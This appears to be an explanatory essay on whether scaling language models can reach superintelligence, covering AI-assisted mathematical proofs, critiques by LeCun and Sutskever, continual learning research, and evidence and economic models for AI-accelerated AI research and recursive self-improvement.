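Most of the clear successes come from fields where results are easy to check. Other mathematicians confirmed the Jacobian counterexample overnight and the Riemann proof in a day. By contrast, Alpöge announced in August that he and Claude had settled a famous question about the geometry of the six-dimensional sphere, but the paper he released was nearly 100 pages long, and the geometer Mohammed Abouzaid complained to Quanta Magazine that it was poorly written. In physics, Defector reports that an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens without obtaining a realistic quantum theory of gravity, and even a plausible one would need an experiment to confirm it.

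When answers are easy to check, developers can use the checks to train models, and a model can make many attempts because the checker discards the bad ones. Ease of checking also affects which successes people hear about. A correct idea in biology may wait years for a test, and a correct theory can at first look worse than the one it replaces. Patel's introduction to his interview *Terence Tao* gives the example of Copernicus, whose circular orbits around the Sun predicted the planets' positions less accurately than Ptolemy's Earth-centred system. A model could already have had such an idea without anyone recognising it. The record therefore probably understates what models can do in fields where ideas are hard to check, though nobody knows by how much.

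Selection can also make models look better than they are, because companies announce the problems their models solve and seldom the ones they fail to solve. The Riemann hypothesis is the result least open to this objection. People had named it in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI, as Yudkowsky points out in a post quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, so it wasn't chosen afterwards for having turned out to be easy. Skilled forecasters had given only a 10% chance that another of the Clay institute's seven Millennium problems would be solved by the end of the year. Yudkowsky expects the methods to generalise to "anything you can definitely test". That would include a great deal of engineering and software, but much less of medicine or politics.

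### Has any model needed a new concept?

People had stated all of these mathematical problems precisely before a model solved them, but a solution can require a new concept even when the question doesn't. The strongest argument that this has happened rests on the Riemann proof. In March 2026 Tao said that mathematicians prize the problem because they are "pretty sure" that solving it requires a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. If he was right, the proof must contain one or the other. The chain of transformations that replaces Stepanov's derivatives is the obvious candidate for a new concept, since mathematicians had known both the old proof and what was missing from it for over fifty years.

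The argument has two weak points. First, Tao's alternative, a new connection, would not require a new concept, and his first look at the proof suggested that it draws on much existing theory. Second, Alpöge says he thought of the chain himself, so even if the chain is a new concept, a person supplied it. According to Understanding AI, it is too early to say whether the proof contains ideas that will be useful elsewhere. HK01's *黎曼猜想迎突破 丘成桐稱震動全世界* reports that the mathematician Shing-Tung Yau said after the announcement that machines are much better at solving problems than at posing important ones.

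The evidence so far suggests that the proof combines known ideas in a new way, with perhaps one new concept that came from a person. That assessment could change as mathematicians shorten and explain the proof. If they find an idea in Claude's part that they can name, teach and use on other problems, a language model will have invented a concept.

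## What might scale leave out, and could AI research supply it?

Critics of scaling argue that more text and computation may never teach a language model to do some things that people do easily. People learn a skill from a few hours of practice, keep learning all their lives, and usually cope with situations unlike any they have met. Even if the critics are right, scaling could lead to superintelligence indirectly, by producing models good enough at AI research to find what is missing.

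### Learning from little experience

Two days after the Riemann proof was announced, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, called such a system "a rather strange kind of superintelligence", as NDTV (2026) reports. He wrote that most 17-year-olds can learn to drive in 20 hours, yet no company has a car that can drive itself everywhere, despite billions of hours of training data. Transformer reports that Waymo's self-driving cars have covered more than 200 million miles. A learner who averages 30 miles an hour covers 600 miles in 20 hours, so Waymo's system has had over 300,000 times as much practice on the road.

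One reader replied that the 17-year-old had 17 years of training, and another replied that self-driving cars already carry paying customers. The example also applies more to AI in general than to language models, because Waymo's driving system isn't a language model.

LeCun puts much of the blame on text. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports his argument that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the largest chatbot learns from everything written online. In talks, LeCun supports this with a comparison of bytes. A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, which at about three bytes each come to 60 to 90 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly 2 megabytes a second:

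$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2\text{ MB} \approx 115\text{ TB}$$

So in four years a child has seen at least as much data as the model has read.

Raw bytes, however, are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. An hour of looking at a bedroom wall counts as 7.2 gigabytes, as much as thousands of books. LeCun replies that repetition is useful, since a learner finds structure by predicting one part of a scene from another. But children born blind miss nearly all of those 115 terabytes and still grow up to reason normally, so the visual data can't be essential to intelligence.

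The comparison also obscures how little language children need. According to the organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train models on small amounts of text, a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Training a model on 30 trillion tokens exposes it to over 200,000 times as many words.

The remedy depends on why models fall short. If they mainly lack data about the physical world, developers can train them on video and robot recordings, which is still scaling in the broad sense. But if models learn too little from each example, more data will help only slowly, and someone has to find a better way for them to learn.

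Dario Amodei of Anthropic doubts that the comparison with children is fair. He told Patel in February 2026 that pretraining lies between human evolution and human learning. A child starts with a brain that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years, while a model starts from random numbers. This is a good explanation for how quickly people learn to see and move, which animals have done throughout that time. But Ilya Sutskever had already told Patel that people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, and evolution had no time to prepare us for those. He concluded that people may have a better learning method.

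### Predicting the gist instead of the details

LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Suppose a video shows somebody pouring coffee into a cup. A generator that has to predict every pixel of the next frame spends much of its effort on splashes and reflections that nobody could predict. JEPA turns each frame into a list of numbers, its representation, and predicts only the next representation. Training reduces the error

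$$\left\| P(E(x)) - E(y) \right\|^2$$

where $x$ is the current frame, $y$ is the next one, $E$ is the network that turns frames into representations, and $P$ is the network that predicts. Since $E$ also learns, it can drop the splashes and keep the level of the coffee.

The model could also reduce its error to zero by giving every frame the same representation, but it would then learn nothing. Designers therefore add a safeguard, such as a penalty when the representations vary too little.

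Meta trained one version, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. Transformer reports that a robot using the model could move unfamiliar objects. It needed little robot data, but the video would take more than a century to watch, so V-JEPA 2 does not learn as efficiently as a child. According to the same article, planning with such models works only for fairly short, specific tasks so far.

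JEPA also benefits from scale. V-JEPA 2 is a transformer, and it improved with more video and more parameters. LeCun's proposal mainly changes what the network predicts and what it learns from. His new company, AMI Labs, is trying to extend JEPA to longer plans.

### Learning after training ends

In The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, Nick Bostrom compares using today's AI to working with a brilliant, well-educated recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". The model can use whatever is in its current text, but its parameters don't change. If a user spends an afternoon teaching it how a company's accounts work, it starts the next conversation without that information unless software has saved it.

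Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, considers this a fundamental design mistake. Supporters of scaling often cite his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argued that general methods using large amounts of computation beat methods that rely on human knowledge. But Sutton told Patel in September 2025 that language models rely heavily on human knowledge, and that he expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them. An animal acts, sees what happens and adjusts. A language model learns to predict what a person would say, not what the world will do, and it isn't changed by what happens after it talks to a user.

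Reinforcement learning with a verifier addresses part of this objection, because the model acts and learns from the result. However, it does so in exercises that developers set up beforehand, and it stops learning before release.

Developers can't simply leave training switched on, because networks tend to forget old material as they learn new material. For example, suppose a very small model estimates how long a delivery will take by adding one number for the route and another for driving at night. It has learned 5 hours for the route and 3 for the night, and correctly predicts 8 hours for a night delivery. Then it trains on a daytime delivery that took 6 hours. The night number played no part in that prediction, so training changes only the route number, from 5 to 6. The model now wrongly predicts 9 hours for the night delivery. Values of 6 and 2 would fit both deliveries, so the model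 had enough capacity to remember both. It would have found those values if it had trained on the two deliveries together instead of one after the other.

Retraining on old and new material together avoids this but is slow and expensive. Letting the model save notes and search them later is cheaper. Genewein and colleagues describe such stores as memory that developers can update without changing the model's parameters. Notes work well for facts, such as which form a client prefers, but probably less well for skills, because people can't write down everything a good surgeon or negotiator has learned from practice.

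Researchers are also looking for safer ways to change the parameters. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta gave a model a large table of memory entries and changed only those most specific to each new fact. This lowered the model's score on older questions by 11%, while changing all its parameters lowered it by 89%. The test covered only facts, so the harder problem of gaining skill on the job remains open.

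Amodei told Patel that this problem may matter less than it seems. He thought that broad training and what a model can learn from a very long text during a task may be enough for most work. He also saw a good chance that developers would solve continual learning within a year or two. If they do, copies of a model could share what each learned on the job.

### Generalising as reliably as people

Sutskever's main worry is that models do well on difficult tests but make mistakes no competent person would. In an example he gave Patel, a user points out a bug in a program. The model apologises, fixes it and introduces a second bug. When the user points that one out, the model brings back the first.

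Sutskever suggested a reason by comparing two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for only 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Models resemble an extreme version of the first student, because developers collect all the competition problems they can find and create more. He suspects that developers also choose training exercises with the public tests in mind, which would make test scores a poor guide to performance elsewhere.

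He concludes that "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers", as quoted in Transformer. He said that the recipe everybody was scaling lacked something, and that trying new ideas would now achieve more than scaling it further. He didn't say that scaling had stopped working.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, takes the opposite view in The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*. He argued at Stanford that researchers had held the field back by being too sure of what scaling could not do, and that some still hold that position because it has become part of their identity. He cited an OpenAI model's disproof of a long-standing mathematical conjecture as evidence.

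Models have repeatedly done what sceptics said they could not, which gives him some support. But disproving a conjecture doesn't answer Sutskever's complaint that brilliance on one task is weak evidence of ability on the next. Altman also conceded that on very long tasks requiring good judgement, language models "seem much worse than people".

Few people still defend the narrowest version of scaling. Semafor's opinion piece *AI 'godfather' LeCun slights Meta's superintelligence chief Wang* (January 2026) called LeCun's doubt about it "more or less consensus". Genewein and colleagues also report fairly broad agreement that the current approach won't produce even human-level AI. They list continual learning, much longer memory and robust decision-making among the capabilities it lacks.

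They expect most of these to be added to the existing recipe. Developers have already added reinforcement learning, long reasoning, search and tools without abandoning the pretrained transformer, and problems such as invented facts have become less common. But they can't rule out that some weaknesses come from learning from a fixed collection of other people's records. A record of what a doctor did, for instance, may not include what the doctor knew when deciding. Fixing such weaknesses might require a different kind of training from the start.

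On this view, Altman and LeCun disagree largely about how much scaling leaves out. Altman's company, OpenAI, didn't get its best results by enlarging GPT-3, and V-JEPA 2, which LeCun helped develop, is a large network trained on enormous amounts of data. Altman and LeCun still disagree about whether a language model should be the foundation.

### What AI companies say about AI research

The indirect route requires only that scaled models become good AI researchers. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". This process is now usually called recursive self-improvement.

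In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May. A typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic added that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models rated how much of the work Claude led. The same month, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that take a skilled person a few days. People still set the priorities. According to Help Net Security's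 *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, a person had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI aims to have a full AI researcher by March 2028.

These figures show that AI now does much of the routine work, but not whether it could discover a better way to learn, which is a vaguer problem than any of the tasks they cover.

### Two research questions without an answer key

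Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on that vaguer kind of problem. They gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, further credits for experiments and full access to the web, but it couldn't look up the papers' answers because they hadn't been published yet. The researchers who wrote the papers, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agent's work.

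The agent did all the engineering without help, but both its papers failed clearly, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. It proposed directions much like the original researchers', then rejected them after tests on small data sets it had put together by hand or made up. In both runs it gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours. AI reviewers raised many of the same objections that the human experts later did, and the agent responded by adding caveats to its findings instead of designing better experiments. It finished with more than half its model budget unspent.

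Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. This makes it less likely that poor agent software caused the failures. But two papers are a very small sample, the graders knew that an AI had written them, and developers have released stronger models since.

The result fits Sutskever's complaint. Agents have beaten human experts at jobs such as training a small model faster, where every attempt gets a score. The agents in this study failed at deciding what would count as good evidence and when to start again. An agent looking for a replacement for today's training methods would have to do both. The indirect route remains possible because people can supply the judgement while AI does the rest, but people would still limit the pace.

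### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The fullest outside check on the companies' claims is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 of its employees.

Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's main findings. Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the rate of improvement had risen 1.9-fold (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training runs did not explain this, and thought AI was probably responsible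 for most of the present acceleration. AI mainly helped people rather than working alone.

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Outsiders can't check much of the case, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defends this in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap. He agrees that AI is speeding up the research but finds it hard to say by how much.

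In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic's August report that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Progress comes from larger training runs and better algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute half. If training runs keep growing at the same rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Finding better algorithms takes labour and experiments. If these matter equally and the computation for experiments stays the same, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times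 the labour. The easiest ideas are also found first, so the requirement rises over time, and Cotra roughly estimates that doubling the pace takes ten times the labour.

That is close to what Anthropic's staff say about themselves. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the best internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI. But the figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In an experiment that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Partly for this reason, METR (2026) had objected in May that an earlier survey of Anthropic staff provided little evidence. So the agreement between 10 and 12 may be a coincidence.

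The technology writer Ramez Naam raised a different objection in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026). He argued that if AI were greatly accelerating AI research, it should show in the results, but on his reading OpenAI's scores on real research tasks had stayed flat. The public Epoch Capabilities Index lends his argument some support, because it has risen hardly any faster since GPT-5 than over the whole period since 2024.

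METR's report is only a partial answer to Naam. It includes unreleased models, which public charts leave out, and Mowshowitz accepts that the data from public models alone could be read as one jump followed by progress at the old pace. The figure is lower when other companies are included, which suggests that the acceleration is either recent or mostly confined to Anthropic. If it is real and general, it should be visible in public models within a year.

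### Why faster researchers still wait for experiments

The only way to find out whether a new training method works is to train a model with it. If a laboratory tested 1,000 ideas, each in a run that used 1% as much computation as its main model, the tests together would use as much computation as training ten main models. AI researchers who came up with the ideas ten times faster wouldn't get the results any sooner unless they also had more computers.

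*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its 2024 research computation on final training runs and 90% on experiments. Small experiments cannot always replace large ones. According to another study the paper cites, algorithmic progress in pretraining has been 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Some of the best improvements would therefore look unimpressive in a small-scale test.

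The key question is how far better thinking can replace experiments. A researcher with good judgement tests fewer bad ideas, and Genewein and colleagues expect capable AI to need fewer experiments for the same reason. They also point out that even digital researchers working at superhuman speed would have to run ever larger experiments and wait for the results, and that nobody can speed up the manufacture of better chips at will. Cunningham and colleagues know of only one attempt to measure how well labour can replace experiments, and they report that it was inconclusive.

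Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that assumes partial replacement:

$$\text{software progress} \propto (\text{labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{research computation})^{0.45}$$

Ten times the labour alone makes progress about 3.5 times as fast, while ten times both the labour and the computing power for experiments makes it ten times as fast. METR tentatively estimated that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more computers for experiments. Taking this into account, he puts AI's share below half. His correction depends on how much computing power Anthropic added, which outsiders can only estimate. It is still a serious correction, because METR ruled out faster growth in training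 runs as the explanation, but experiments are a separate use of computers.

### Feedback that grows and feedback that fades

Even if AI accelerates AI research, the acceleration may not sustain itself. Suppose people find an improvement worth 10 points of ability. The better model helps find a further improvement, which helps find another. Whether this process sustains itself depends on the return, meaning how many points each point gained in one round leads to in the next.

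| | Return of 0.6 | Return of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| First improvement | 10 | 10 |
| Round 1 | 6 | 12 |
| Round 2 | 3.6 | 14.4 |
| Round 3 | 2.2 | 17.3 |
| Round 10 | 0.06 | 62 |
| Total after ten rounds | 25 | 322 |

Each round adds more than the one before if the return is above 1, as with 1.2, and less if it is below 1. With a return of 0.6, the total never exceeds 25 points.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether AI progress is self-sustaining, meaning that it would keep accelerating with no growth in human staff, training computation or other outside inputs. By their calculation, this requires each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Reports from engineers suggest a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, which corresponds to a return of about 0.6. The researchers describe this as a rough calculation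 on uncertain data, and add that the return seems to have been rising lately.

A fading process can still speed up progress a great deal. In the table, it turned 10 points into 25, and a return of only 0.5 would double the original gain. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace has doubled therefore doesn't show that the process can sustain itself. Cotra observes that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration simply continued, but this requires the return to stay above 1.

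METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next 12 months, whether in algorithms, computation or data. It was not confident about this, because its view had changed several times as it got more information.

Revenue can also strengthen the feedback. Better models earn more, and the income buys computers for training and experiments. Cunningham and colleagues show that adding this feedback can push the whole system past the boundary even if research alone would not. They expect it to work more slowly because it requires building data centres.

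The return can also rise at first and then fall. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process 100 times more efficient cuts the total computation to 50.5% of what it was. Progress would surge and then stall until somebody improved the other process. Cunningham and colleagues think such spurts are likely, because AI will probably help most with parts of the work where results are easy to check.

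They also describe a narrow acceleration, in which AI keeps getting better at optimising algorithms, and perhaps at mathematics and programming, while its broader abilities improve at the old pace. METR's evidence, which comes mainly from well-specified tasks, is compatible with this.

The indirect route's contribution may therefore depend on whether laboratories can measure the missing abilities. Data efficiency looks feasible to measure, because a program can count how many hours of driving or pages of text a new method needs to reach a given standard. Continual learning is harder, but a laboratory could test a model on a job each month and check that it has forgotten nothing. Reliable generalisation is the hardest, because the test has to contain situations that nobody prepared the model for, and each one stops being unfamiliar once developers train against it. Genewein and colleagues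 warn that self-improvement could stall or go wrong if tests of general intelligence don't improve as fast as the models.
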